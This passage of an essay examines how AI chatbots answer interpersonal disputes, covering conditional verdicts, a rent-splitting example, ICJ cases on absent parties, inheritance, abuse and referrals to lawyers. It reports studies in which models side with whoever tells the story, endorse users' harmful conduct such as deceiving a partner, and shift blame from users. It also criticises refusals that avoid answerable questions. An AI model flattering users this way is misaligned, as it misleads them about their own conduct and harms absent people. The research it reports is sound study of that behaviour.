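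A complete answer eliminates all but one group, while a partial answer eliminates at least one but leaves several. "Tom was entitled to the £80" eliminates three of the six. If Mira was abroad when the burn appeared, that eliminates one more and leaves two. "Flatmates should share costs fairly" eliminates nothing because it is true in all six groups, and a bare "it depends" also eliminates nothing.

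By this measure, a conditional verdict may look just as empty. "If Tom burned the worktop, he owes you £300" leaves every amount possible, because Mira still doesn't know whether he burned it. Groenendijk and Stokhof noticed the same difficulty with yes-or-no questions, and added a category of indirect answers to deal with it. An indirect answer gives the asker a second question that can lead to her answer. Mira may know nobody who can tell her what Tom owes, but she can ask the cleaner whether Tom burned the worktop, even if the cleaner has no view about the money.

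The chatbot should say what Tom owes if he burned the worktop and what he owes if he didn't, so that whatever Mira learns about the burn will settle what he owes. If it covers only the first case and she learns that he didn't burn it, she still has no verdict.

Someone must also be able to answer the second question without already knowing the verdict. Groenendijk and Stokhof call two questions conversationally equivalent if the asker has to assume that anyone who can answer one can answer the other. An indirect answer is worthless if it only leads to an equivalent question. "It depends on whether Tom treated you fairly" has this fault, even if the chatbot adds a verdict for each case, because anyone who could tell Mira whether Tom treated her fairly could also tell her who was right.

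What counts as an answer also depends on what the asker knows. If Mira watched Tom put the pan down, "whoever burned it pays" is a complete answer for her. If she has told the chatbot what she saw, it shouldn't still say "if Tom burned it" as though it had no evidence either way. It can say once that it is relying on her account, then give the verdict that follows.

### Facts, agreements, laws and standards

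So far the verdict has depended on a fact, but it can also depend on what the people agreed to, local law, or a standard of fairness. Each requires a different way of finding out.

Mira and Tom may have agreed when they moved in to split the cost of any damage equally. Their old messages would show this, and they are worth checking before anyone looks for photographs, because under such an agreement it hardly matters who left the pan on the worktop.

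Local law determines whether the landlord could charge Mira the price of a new worktop for one that was ten years old. A chatbot can often look this up once it knows where the flat is, so it should ask Mira where she lives instead of ending its reply with "It depends on where you live."

A standard of fairness is a rule for dividing something, such as equal shares or shares in proportion to use. If Mira and Tom accept the same facts but disagree about the standard, no photograph or statute will settle their dispute. The chatbot can still calculate the shares under each standard, and the results may differ less than you would expect from their argument.

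### Splitting the rent

*Next time you consult an AI chatbot, remember one thing*, a New York Times story reprinted in the Oman Observer, describes a dispute of this kind between two roommates in New York. Emily Willrich and her roommate had found an apartment in which one bedroom was much larger than the other. Willrich wanted the smaller room, but they couldn't agree on how much less she should pay. Her roommate asked ChatGPT whether it was fair to count the common areas, which would make the split more even, and it replied that she was right. When Willrich asked whether the split shouldn't depend on bedroom size instead, ChatGPT told her that she was "absolutely right" and listed reasons. They eventually took a different apartment with equal bedrooms.

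Each woman got a firm verdict when she needed a conditional one. Neither question contained any figures in the story's account, so ChatGPT's answers didn't show how far apart the two were. Invented figures can show what a better reply could have done. Suppose the rent is $3,000 a month and the bedrooms measure 200 and 120 square feet, with the bedrooms accounting for 60% of the apartment's value and the common areas for 40%.

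To divide by area, the flatmates first share the cost of the common areas equally. That cost is 40% of $3,000, or $1,200, so each pays $600. They then divide the remaining $1,800 in proportion to the size of the bedrooms. The larger room has 200 of the 320 square feet, so its share is $1,125, and the smaller has 120, so its share is $675. The totals are $1,725 for the larger room and $1,275 for the smaller.

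The other standard is based on what the rooms are worth to these two people, regardless of area. Each writes down how much more a month she would pay for the larger room than for the smaller one. If one writes $300 and the other $400, the one who wrote $400 takes the larger room and pays $350 more than her flatmate, the midpoint of the two figures. The rents are then $1,675 and $1,325.

| Rule | Larger room | Smaller room |
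|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| By valuation | $1,675 | $1,325 |
| By area, counting common areas | $1,725 | $1,275 |
| By bedroom area alone | $1,875 | $1,125 |

Before anyone chooses between valuation and area, the chatbot can say that an equal split is wrong by either standard, and that choosing one over the other changes each person's rent by only $50. The flatmates could have been arguing over any rent from $1,125 to $1,500 for the smaller room. "It depends on the standard" now comes with what Groenendijk and Stokhof call a partial answer, which rules out most of that range.

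The chatbot can also tell the flatmates that, on these figures, the roommate is right that the common areas count, since both women will use the kitchen. Dividing the whole rent by bedroom area would make the larger room cost $750 more than the smaller one, although neither woman thinks the larger room is worth more than an extra $400. But counting the common areas still leaves a large discount for the smaller room.

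The size of the discount depends on the assumption that the bedrooms account for 60% of the apartment's value. If that share is *w*, the smaller room costs 1,500 − 375*w* dollars, which is $1,350 at 40% and $1,200 at 80%. At about 47%, the area rule gives the same rents as the valuations. The two flatmates argued about whether to count the common areas, but it would have been more useful to discuss how much weight to give them.

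A chatbot might go further and recommend one standard. Under the area rule, the larger room costs $450 more than the smaller one, which is more than either flatmate would pay for it, so both would rather have the smaller room. At a difference of $350, neither would want to swap. Valuation has a weakness too, because people can misstate what a room is worth to them. If the flatmate who values the larger room at $400 writes $320, she saves $20 a month, though she loses the room if she writes less than $300. Area is harder to misstate. If the flatmates still can't choose, they could split the difference at $1,700 and $1,300. Some standards are much further apart than this, and some can't be ranked at all, but a chatbot shouldn't assume so before doing the arithmetic.

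### Too many branches

One objection to conditional verdicts is that real disputes have more than one open point. If a verdict depends on five yes-or-no points, there are 32 combinations. A chatbot that listed a verdict for each would meet the definition of a conditional verdict, but few people would read the whole list.

The chatbot can merge many of these combinations because they lead to the same verdict. If Mira and Tom agreed to share all damage equally, it doesn't need separate branches for whether Tom, Mira or a guest was careless.

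If too many branches remain, the chatbot can give the most likely verdict and the fact that would reverse it: "Tom probably owes you £300, because you were away during the week when the burn seems to have appeared. If the landlord's photographs show the burn before you left, that changes." Mira then knows what to check without having to read every branch. The chatbot should mention the fact most likely to turn out differently, with some preference for facts she can easily check. If she can easily supply the fact herself, it is better to ask her first.

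This shortcut can hide a lot of doubt. Suppose a verdict for Mira holds only if the chatbot is right about all five points, and it is 90% sure of each. If the points are independent, the verdict has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of holding. That barely justifies "probably", even though every step looked safe. A verdict that would survive a mistake on most of the points is much more secure. The chatbot should judge how likely the verdict is as a whole and tell Mira if it is close to a coin toss.

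People may also remember only the branch they like. Mira could read "if Tom burned the worktop, you are right", stop there, and send it to him. The chatbot can't prevent this, but it can choose conditions that are hard to judge out of resentment. If it writes "If Tom was being selfish, you are right", Mira can easily decide that he was. With "If the burn was there before 3 June, Tom didn't cause it", she has something to look up, and she might find that it goes against her.

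### How often models state an assumption

Even a chatbot that gives a single answer can briefly state its assumptions. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this. They took 142 factual questions and made a second version of each by removing the main thing it was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They gave both versions to five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b.

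The models asked for clarification, or occasionally refused, on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. They answered the other 471, and only 27 of those answers (5.7%) stated an assumption or noted that something was missing. A short phrase such as "If you mean Geronimo, the Apache" would have been enough to state the assumption. The error rate among attempted answers was 52.0%, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions.

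The wording of the wrong answers gave readers little sign that a question was incomplete. Models used hedges such as "I think" or "might" in 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Such hedges are also less useful than a stated assumption. A reader who sees "I think it was the Apache" knows the answer is in doubt but not what the doubt is about, whereas "if you mean Geronimo" gives her an assumption she can correct.

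Scoring methods can discourage models from asking for clarification. The two people who marked the replies agreed closely, but both had often marked a request for the missing detail as a wrong answer. The researchers found this in a later check and reclassified 247 replies. A developer who trained a model on the original marks would have been teaching it to guess. Sadi and colleagues recommend crediting requests for clarification as a separate outcome and recording whether the model disclosed its assumptions.

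The 5.7% figure probably doesn't carry over directly to disputes. The models were answering quiz questions with missing information, and they were told to answer concisely, which may have discouraged caveats. The count of 27 came from a computer search for certain phrases, which could have missed assumptions worded unusually. The researchers also tested no commercial chatbots and kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. But a dispute gives a model more to assume, and a hidden assumption is harder to notice in a long story than in a question about "this chief".

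### Hedging and ruling

Other research treats "it depends" as a sign of conversational receptiveness, psychologists' term for language that shows a willingness to engage with somebody else's view, even in disagreement. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score replies for ten features of such language. Hedging counts in a reply's favour, and the scoring instructions list "it depends" as an example, but they exclude "empty filler" that puts no real limit on a claim.

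The researchers also classified what each reply concluded, using a separate set of instructions. These put "depends" in a mixed category, together with replies that blame both sides or nobody. This was reasonable for their purposes, since they wanted to pick out the replies that clearly blamed the user. But the category would include a carefully worked conditional verdict as well as a remark that both people have a point, so counting mixed replies as evasions would give too high a figure.

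Softer wording can skew tests of sycophancy in a similar way. Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite comments from r/AmItheAsshole in more receptive language while keeping the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored much higher on common measures of sycophancy, which count validation and a positive tone as warning signs.

In one experiment, 200 participants each compared original and softened replies to five posts. Softening raised the average quality rating of human comments by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale. Model-written replies gained only 0.13 points, probably because they were already fairly receptive. Because every reply said that the user was in the wrong, the result supports stating a verdict gently but not replacing it with "it depends".

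That replacement can happen by accident. To detect it, Isley and colleagues gave models the same dispute twice, once in the user's own voice and once as a story about "Person A". They scored each pair of replies 1 if the model was easier on the user, 0 if it was easier on Person A, and ½ if it blamed both equally. An average above 0.5 means the model favours the user. Without special instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50.

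This is a better result than Li, Menon and colleagues got with older models, all of which were easier on users than on strangers. The two studies aren't directly comparable, though. Isley and colleagues told the model that compared the replies to prefer "same" when unsure and to ignore differences in how harshly criticism was worded. Both instructions pull the average towards 0.5.

Telling the models to be more receptive changed their verdicts. Claude's average rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. The researchers then told each model to write its ordinary reply first and reword it afterwards without changing the verdict. The replies became much more receptive, but the averages rose only to 0.48 and 0.50.

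A chatbot could follow the same order with a conditional verdict, first working out what Tom owes Mira in each case and only then considering how to tell her. If it starts by looking for gentle words, it can easily say "it depends" and leave out the second case.

The content of a reply may affect what users do next more than its tone does. Cinoo Lee, a psychologist who co-wrote a study of sycophantic chatbots in the journal *Science*, told reporters that her team also tried delivering the same content in a more neutral tone, and it made no difference to the results (Fortune, 2026). Lee concluded that what counts is "what the AI tells you about your actions". If that holds for disputes like Mira's, a more neutral tone won't protect her from a reply that mentions only the conditions under which she wins.

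## Verdicts on people who are not in the conversation

When a chatbot tells Mira that Tom owes her £300 if he burned the worktop, it is still giving a verdict on Tom, though a conditional one. It has worked out his debt without hearing from him, and he might have replied that Mira had promised to pay for any damage to the kitchen.

Tom is an absent opponent, since Mira's quarrel is with him and the chatbot has heard only her side. A verdict can also decide the rights of an absent third person, someone with whom the askers have no quarrel. Suppose Ana and Sofia ask how to divide their late father's money, and the answer determines how much their brother Daniel gets. An absent opponent can usually respond before anything happens, because Mira has to ask Tom for the money and he can refuse. Daniel may not get that chance if his sisters control the estate and pay out the money before he hears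 about the question.

### Hearing the other side

Judges have a duty to hear the other side (*audi alteram partem*). Before a judge rules against someone, that person must know what the claim is and have a fair chance to answer it. The judge only has to offer the chance, so if Tom ignored a summons from a small claims court, the court could rule without him.

One reason for the duty to hear the accused is accuracy, because they often know something nobody else knows. Another is respect. Most people would feel wronged if a judge fined them without letting them speak, even if the fine was correct and nothing they said could have changed it.

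A chatbot can't summon Tom, but it can make its verdict more accurate by asking Mira what he said when she complained, or by having her paste in his messages, though she chooses which ones. As for respect, a private opinion that binds nobody wrongs Tom much less than a fine would. Mira's mother has probably formed a view of him without hearing his side, and few people would say she violated his rights. Respect matters more when people will act on the opinion before he can reply.

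Even a full record of what the other person said may not be enough for a fair verdict. In Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said*, a reporter describes giving ChatGPT the transcript of a tense conversation with her boyfriend. Its answer suggested that she was the one doing the emotional labour. She got a more useful answer after she told it not to cast blame, gave it a text message from him and asked, "What's missing on my end?" She then recognised that he had been doing a lot of extra work, such as making her dinner when she worked late. This was only one couple, and ChatGPT may have been repeating a stereotype about women instead of favouring whoever asked. Still, a chatbot can easily, without being told to, raise the question of what the user might be missing.

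### Monetary Gold, Nauru and East Timor

The classic case on absent third parties is the International Court of Justice's *Case of the Monetary Gold Removed from Rome in 1943* (1954). The Court can settle a dispute between states only if they consent. German forces took gold from Rome in 1943, and an arbitrator later decided that it belonged to Albania. France, Britain and the United States had agreed to give Albania's gold to Britain, as partial payment of an earlier judgment against Albania, unless Albania or Italy applied to the Court within 90 days. Italy applied, arguing that Albania owed it compensation because of a law of January 1945, but Albania took no part in the case.

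Britain argued that the Court only had to choose between Britain and Italy, which had both consented. The Court called this an over-simplification. It could award Italy the gold only if it found that Albania had wronged Italy, so Albania's legal interests would form "the very subject-matter of the decision". The judges unanimously declined to rule on Italy's claim. By thirteen votes to one, they also declined to say whether that claim would take priority over Britain's, because the question arose only if Italy had a valid claim.

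Italy's lawyer had told the judges that Italy wouldn't object if they treated the question of priority as hypothetical. They refused, partly because the other states had not agreed. A chatbot doesn't need anyone's agreement to give a conditional verdict, so it can't decline for that reason.

The Court reached the opposite result when Nauru, a Pacific island state, sued Australia over land that phosphate mining had devastated before independence. Australia, which had governed the island under a United Nations trusteeship shared with Britain and New Zealand, objected that a finding against it would also be a finding against them. The International Court of Justice (1992) answered that a ruling might well have implications for the two absent states, but that it didn't need to decide anything about them first. It could examine Australia's own obligations, so it could not decline the case. It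 left open whether Australia would have to pay for all the damage or only part of it.

In 1995, the International Court of Justice had to decide whether it could judge Australia's treaty with Indonesia over the seabed near East Timor. Indonesia had taken over the territory in the 1970s, and Portugal, the former colonial power, sued Australia for making the treaty. According to the United Nations' *Case Concerning East Timor (Portugal v. Australia)*, a summary of the judgment, Portugal insisted that it was complaining only about Australia. The judges declined to rule, by fourteen votes to two. They thought they couldn't say whether Australia had acted lawfully without first deciding whether Indonesia had the power to make treaties for East Timor, and Indonesia had not consented to the Court's jurisdiction.

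Portugal also argued that the Court could take Indonesia's lack of authority as given because United Nations resolutions had already settled the matter. The Court found that the resolutions hadn't settled it. In other disputes, someone with authority has settled the point. If a small claims court has found that Tom burned the worktop, a chatbot can start from that finding without hearing his side again.

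The judges who dissented in the East Timor case thought that the Court had given up too early. Judge Weeramantry would have judged Australia purely on its own duties to the people of East Timor. Judge Skubiszewski thought that the Court could at least have ruled on the territory's status. The majority did record that both sides accepted the right of the people of East Timor to self-determination. The disagreement shows how much can depend on how a claim is described, since it is hard to separate "Australia made an unlawful treaty" from "Indonesia had no right to make that treaty".

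Australia, the defendant, raised the rights of the absent states in both cases, and it had an obvious interest in doing so. Sincere concern for someone who is absent can also serve the interests of the party who raises it.

The Court would have declined in *Monetary Gold* even if it had known every fact about the Albanian law, because Albania had not agreed to be judged. A chatbot doesn't need such consent, but it can learn from these cases how to divide up an answer. A person's absence is no reason to withhold any part of the verdict that the chatbot can reach without first deciding something about that person.

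### Dividing an inheritance

Ana and Sofia's father left £300,000 to his three children. The sisters tell a chatbot that he had already given their brother Daniel £60,000, and they ask how to divide the money fairly.

If the gift counts towards Daniel's share, the total to divide is £360,000, or £120,000 each. Daniel has already had half of his share, so he gets another £60,000. If the gift doesn't count, each of them gets £100,000. They might also agree that only part of it should count.

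| How much of the gift counts | Ana | Sofia | Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £100,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Half | £110,000 | £110,000 | £80,000 |
| All | £120,000 | £120,000 | £60,000 |

The chatbot can say straight away that Ana and Sofia should receive the same amount as each other. This holds in every row and requires no finding about Daniel, so it resembles the Nauru case. (The chatbot should check that their father gave neither of them anything similar. If he had given Ana £15,000 and every gift counted, she would get £110,000, Sofia £125,000 and Daniel £65,000.)

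Whether the gift counts is more like *Monetary Gold*, because ruling that it does would move £40,000 from Daniel to the two sisters who are asking. Daniel might say that the £60,000 was payment for two years of nursing their father, or that it was a loan he has repaid. His sisters' agreement adds little, because both gain from the same answer.

American federal courts handle such cases under the Rules of Civil Procedure's *Rule 19. Required Joinder of Parties*. If a judgment might in practice harm the interests of an absent person, the court must bring that person into the case when it can. When it can't, the judge decides "in equity and good conscience" whether to continue, and considers four factors:

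- how much a judgment might harm the absent person or the people already in the case
- whether the court could reduce that harm by shaping the remedy or adding protections
- whether a judgment without the absent person would be adequate
- whether the claimant would have an adequate remedy if the court dismissed the case.

The possible harm to Daniel is large, but the sisters can avoid almost all of it by holding back the money that depends on the gift until they have heard from him. In every row of the table, each sister gets at least £100,000 and Daniel gets at least £60,000, so they could pay out that £260,000 now and keep back the other £40,000. If the whole gift counts, each sister gets another £20,000, and if none of it does, Daniel gets the £40,000.

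The advisory committee's notes on Rule 19 also suggest that a court may write to an absent person about the case. A chatbot could offer to draft a message asking Daniel what the £60,000 was for. The chatbot should also ask what the will says and where their father lived, because the will or local law may determine whether such a gift counts, regardless of what seems fair.

The committee that rewrote the rule in 1966 thought that some courts had paid too much attention to labels, such as whether an absent person was "indispensable", and too little to what would happen if the case went ahead without that person. A chatbot that answers "I can't discuss people who aren't here" makes the same mistake. Giving Ana and Sofia that answer would protect Daniel no better than telling them to hold back £40,000, and it would leave them free to divide the money however they liked.

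### Does hearing only one side always justify declining?

One could argue that a chatbot should never rule on a quarrel after hearing only one side. Judges have to hear the defendant even when a case looks easy, and it may look easy only because the defendant hasn't spoken. People also leave things out when they describe their own quarrels. Some lie, but many remember what hurt them better than what they did.

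Applied strictly, this would rule out answering almost any question about a quarrel. It would also condemn ordinary advice. A solicitor who has heard only a new client's account tells the client whether the claim looks strong and warns them what the other side will probably say. Nobody thinks this is unfair to the other side, because the solicitor isn't going to impose a decision on anyone.

The strict argument also leaves out the fact that an admission is better evidence than an accusation. To see how large the difference can be, suppose that 200 people each ask about a quarrel, and that 100 of them are in the right. Ninety-five of those 100 tell a story that makes them look right, and so do 60 of the 100 who are in the wrong.

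Of the 155 people who then tell a favourable story, 95 (61%) are in the right. That is only slightly better than the 50% the chatbot would have assumed before reading the story. But of the 45 people whose story counts against them, 40 (89%) are in the wrong. The chatbot should therefore move only a little towards Mira when her story favours her, but it can be fairly confident she is in the wrong when her story counts against her. Different figures would give a similar result as long as people in the wrong often sound right and people in the right seldom sound wrong.

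### How models treat the absent person

The argument for declining would be stronger if language models couldn't make this correction and just accepted the user's account, as many have come close to doing.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from r/AmItheAsshole in which the community had blamed the poster. On average, the models told posters they were not at fault in 51% of cases. The researchers also collected 6,560 statements in which people described doing something potentially harmful, such as deceiving someone. Among replies that clearly took a position, 47% endorsed what the user had done.

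They then ran two experiments to test how such replies affect people. In one, 804 participants imagined being a poster whom the forum had blamed. Some read a reply that affirmed the poster's actions, and others read one that agreed with the forum. On a seven-point scale, those who read the affirming reply rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right. They were also 1.45 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

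In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot again felt more in the right, by 1.04 points, and less willing to make repairs, by 0.49 points, though both differences were smaller this time. The sycophantic chatbot also mentioned the other person less often and said less about that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may be why people became less willing to make amends.

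People don't seem to notice when a chatbot sides with them. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that the more than 2,400 participants in the *Science* version of the study rated affirming and non-affirming chatbots as equally objective. The models rarely wrote that a user was "right". When one user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, the model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Mira might take such a reply as neutral, though it clears the user and leaves out the girlfriend's view.

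The experiments compared two chatbots, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the sycophantic one hardening people and how much from the other softening them. Some participants may also have owed no apology, because nobody checked who was in the right in the 800 real conflicts, but the chatbots had no way of checking either.

If a chatbot sides with whoever is talking, its verdicts don't show who is right. If it would also have told Tom that he was right, its verdict for Mira gives her no reason to think that she is. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 research by Cheng and others in which models affirmed opposite sides of a dispute depending on who told the story. ChatGPT did the same with the two roommates in New York.

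BayesBench, which came out in July 2026, tracks how this bias develops during a conversation. The researchers took 100 posts from the same forum and split each into segments, which the models received one at a time. In one condition the model only read the segments, while in the other a program played the poster and talked with the model. After each step, the researchers measured how likely the model thought it was that the poster was at fault.

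These results come from seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In conversation, the models were less likely to blame the poster than when they read the same evidence. The gap was widest early on, when the story was mostly background. It narrowed for larger models as more damaging facts arrived, while smaller ones tended to keep siding with the user. By the end, conversation had increased the error for posters who were at fault and reduced it for those who weren't. These effects mostly cancelled out, so the average error rose clearly in only two of the seven models.

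The models were more one-sided during the conversations than in their final verdicts. On 14% to 19% of turns, they shifted responsibility from the poster to other people. When the simulated poster accepted blame, the models argued against blame that was deserved on 6% to 20% of turns. In posts where the poster was at fault, the worst details tended to come late. A chatbot that comforts Mira after her first message may therefore have taken her side before she mentions the hot pan.

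The models in BayesBench are small and old by late-2026 standards, and the three newer commercial models that Isley and colleagues tested treated a user and a stranger almost equally, so it seems developers can reduce the bias. Until they do, the bias is another reason for a chatbot to be slower to side with the asker, but it is no reason to withhold a verdict against them.

### Judging the asker's own conduct

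An AI could judge what the asker did, as she describes it, and make no finding about the absent person's motives. This rule is more plausible than declining altogether, because Mira knows what she did but can only guess at Tom's motives.

Psychiatrists follow a similar rule. In 1964, the magazine *Fact* asked psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, who was running for president, was psychologically fit for the job. Of the 2,417 who responded, 1,189 said he was unfit, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Remains Committed to Supporting Goldwater Rule*. Some also explained their view in writing, though they had never examined him, according to Psychiatric News' *As Another Election Looms, the Goldwater Rule Remains Relevant as Ever*. Goldwater later won a defamation suit against the magazine.

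In 1973, the American Psychiatric Association adopted what became known as the Goldwater rule. A psychiatrist may discuss psychiatric issues in general, but may not give a professional opinion on a public figure without an examination and proper authorisation. The association's ethics committee has since clarified that the rule also covers reassuring opinions, such as a statement that a public figure has no mental disorder.

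Suppose Leila asks a chatbot whether her brother is a narcissist. It shouldn't say yes or no. It can explain what clinicians mean by the word, then discuss what he did. His promise that she could stay in the house counts whether or not he has a personality disorder. The Goldwater rule concerns public statements, and a diagnosis in a private chat does less damage, but Leila could still send her brother a screenshot of it.

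The narrower rule needs some adjusting because the asker's conduct can't always be judged on its own. Suppose Mira called Tom a thief in front of his colleagues. The chatbot can tell her that this was wrong without judging Tom, even if he owes her all the money. But if she asks whether she was wrong to stop speaking to him, that depends on what he did, so the chatbot should answer conditionally.

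The rule also has a gap, because it covers the asker's conduct and the absent person's motives but not the absent person's conduct. Mira can report Tom's conduct more reliably than his motives. If his message says only "£220, all settled", the chatbot can say that he should have explained the deduction without knowing whether he was hiding something or was just in a hurry.

If Mira insists on knowing whether Tom meant to cheat her, the chatbot can describe what evidence would suggest that he did or didn't. For example, a message in which Tom mentioned the burn before the landlord found it would count against him. This gives her something to look for, and it is fairer to Tom than a guess about his character.

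A chatbot that applied the rule mechanically would find fault only with the user, replacing a bias towards the user with the opposite bias. In the Michigan Public story, the family therapist Faith Drew recommends asking a chatbot, "What is my role in the conflict?" This is good advice for most quarrels, but some users have done nothing wrong, and the chatbot should be willing to tell them so.

### When the asker describes abuse

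Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her husband reads her messages, controls her bank card, and pushed her against a wall last week after she came home late. She asks whether she was wrong to argue with him. The chatbot has only her account and can't verify any of it.

"I can't judge without hearing from your husband" would be a terrible reply because it would treat whether the push was wrong as an open question and might confirm what he has been telling her. The same rule about conduct applies here. Pushing her against a wall was wrong whatever she said to him, so the chatbot can tell her that what she describes is abuse and that arguing with him didn't make it her fault. It doesn't have to diagnose him or explain why he did it.

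Several suggestions that help in an ordinary quarrel could be dangerous here. The chatbot shouldn't invite her to consider her role in the conflict, or suggest that she show her husband the conversation or ask him for his account. He reads her messages, so the chat itself may put her at risk. The chatbot should ask whether she is safe now and whether he can see what she writes, and tell her how to reach emergency help or a domestic violence service.

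Her account might be false or incomplete, and abusive people sometimes present themselves as victims. This problem affects some parts of the reply much more than others. Telling her where to find a safe place to stay does little harm if her account is false, but withholding that information could leave her badly hurt if it is true. The chatbot therefore needs much less confidence in her account to give safety advice than to help punish her husband.

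A chatbot should take more care when someone wants something to use against a person who is absent. If a mother asks it to state for a custody hearing that her children's father is unfit, it should decline, because the verdict would decide his rights and the children's on evidence that nobody has tested. It can still help her write down what happened, with dates, for a court that can also hear from him.

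Abusive people also ask chatbots for advice, and they may not describe themselves as abusive. A man might complain that his wife has become secretive and won't let him check her phone any more. A chatbot that accepted his account of himself as the injured party might help him get the phone. But it can tell him plainly that he should stop, even without his wife's side, because by his own account he has been monitoring her messages and wants to continue.

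## Disputes that need a lawyer or a doctor

A chatbot that won't rule on a dispute can refer the user to a professional. "Ask a solicitor" or "talk to her doctor" is sometimes the best advice available, but it is also an easy way to avoid an awkward question, since hardly anybody objects to a suggestion to see a professional. A referral is justified only if the part of the verdict the chatbot withholds depends on something a professional has and the chatbot lacks.

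### What a professional has

Five things could make the difference.

| What the professional has | A question that turns on it | A question that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Examination of the body or the file | Did last month's fall cause Dad's back pain? | Should my brother have told me about the fall? |
| Power to act | How do I get back into my flat tonight? | Was my landlord allowed to change the locks? |
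| Legal accountability | Should I sign away my injury claim for $40,000? | Did I win a £40 bet? |
| Confidentiality | Was my partner wrong to leave, given the tax fraud I helped with? | Was my partner wrong to leave without notice? |
| Local knowledge | How does our family court treat a parent who moves away? | Did he break his promise to call on Sundays? |

A user can upload a contract or a scan, so a chatbot can examine much of what a professional would. But it can't press on a sore abdomen or order a blood test. It also sees only the papers the user chose to upload, while a lawyer can demand the rest from the other side.

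A client can sue a lawyer who misses a deadline, and the lawyer's insurance will often pay. AI companies resist similar duties. According to *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026), OpenAI told a California court in November 2026 that it should not have to meet the standard that requires psychotherapists to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats. Accountability doesn't make a professional's answer correct, so it justifies a referral mainly when a mistake would be expensive and hard to undo, as with the injury claim.

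Some users can't explain a dispute without admitting something damaging, such as tax fraud. The law usually keeps what a client tells a lawyer confidential, but a conversation with a chatbot may be used as evidence. The chatbot should tell users this before they give the details.

The topic of a dispute doesn't determine whether it needs a professional. If two sisters disagree about whose turn it is to drive their mother to the hospital, a doctor can't answer that any better than a chatbot can. Legal expertise also doesn't help a solicitor work out who burned Mira's worktop.

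### Information and advice

Court clerks face a similar problem, because people without lawyers ask them for help and courts forbid them to give legal advice. A clerk may provide information, such as which form to use, what it costs to file and when it is due, but may not advise someone which claim to bring or whether it will succeed. Law librarians follow a similar rule. They will help a reader find the statute on security deposits, but they won't say how it applies to her landlord.

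Clerks have a good reason for this. They work for the court that will decide the case, so helping one side with its strategy would be unfair to the other. Librarians may not know enough about the reader's case. A chatbot doesn't work for the court, and it can ask the user about the case.

John Greacen, a court administrator, complained in a 1995 article that nobody had properly defined "legal advice", and that court clerks were turning away questions they could have answered. The phrase became a pretext for not answering, though few clerks intended it that way.

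The distinction between information and advice works worst for the question "who is right?", because any answer applies a rule to a particular person. Under this distinction, "A landlord usually can't charge the price of a new worktop for an old one" is information, while "Your landlord charged you too much" is advice. But if Mira has already told the chatbot the worktop's age and price, the second statement follows from the first with a little arithmetic, so it would be odd to give her the first and refuse her the second.

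In the United States, the distinction also has legal force, since states forbid unlicensed people to practise law. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, describes how these rules once varied between states. An 1842 law in New Hampshire let every citizen over 21 practise, and Indiana's constitution of 1851 gave the same right to every voter. Illinois was stricter, and in *Robb v. Smith* (1841) its Supreme Court rejected a brief because an unlicensed agent had signed it. The court explained that the limit protected litigants from the "unskillfulness of pretenders". By the end of the century, corporations were also competing with lawyers for legal work, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services.

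The need to protect clients from incompetence is a reason to refer them to someone competent, but the wish to protect lawyers from competition isn't, at least from the asker's point of view. The rules also differ between countries. In England, anyone may give ordinary legal advice, and only certain legal activities, such as conducting a lawsuit for someone else, require authorisation. If a chatbot told Mira that the law forbids it to advise her about a flat in England, the reply would fail the truth test.

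*(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But...* (2024), by Inyoung Cheong and colleagues, describes workshops in which 20 legal experts discussed how a chatbot should respond to people with legal problems. The experts mostly wanted it to help users find relevant information and work out what to ask, but were wary of definite judgments about a user's case. They worried about confidentiality and about who would be liable for mistakes, and both worries remain reasonable. But they had in mind the models of that time, which invented cases more readily than today's do and often couldn't look up the current law.

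### How courts refer without abandoning a case

Courts also send questions to people who know more, but they rarely send the whole dispute away.

Under a doctrine called primary jurisdiction, an American court can leave an issue to a government agency with special expertise. In *United States v. Western Pacific Railroad* (1956), the Army had shipped steel bomb casings filled with napalm gel, without the parts that would set them off. The railroads charged the rate for incendiary bombs, and the government wanted to pay the lower rate for gasoline in steel drums. The Supreme Court held that the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated rail rates, should first decide which rate applied. The answer depended on why bombs cost more to carry, which the Commission knew far more about than a judge did.

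In *Reiter v. Cooper* (1993), the Court said that the judge normally pauses the case to give the parties a reasonable chance to get the agency's ruling. The judge keeps the power to decide the case, and may dismiss it only if this wouldn't unfairly disadvantage the parties.

A federal court can do something similar, called certification, when it has to apply a state law that is unclear. It sends a written question to the state's highest court, usually with a statement of the facts, and uses the answer to decide the case.

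A chatbot can copy most of this. It can identify the one issue that needs a doctor, write a question for the asker to take to the doctor, and offer to return to the dispute once she has an answer. But it can't pause a deadline while she looks for a lawyer, so the reply should start with any deadline she faces.

### What a good referral contains

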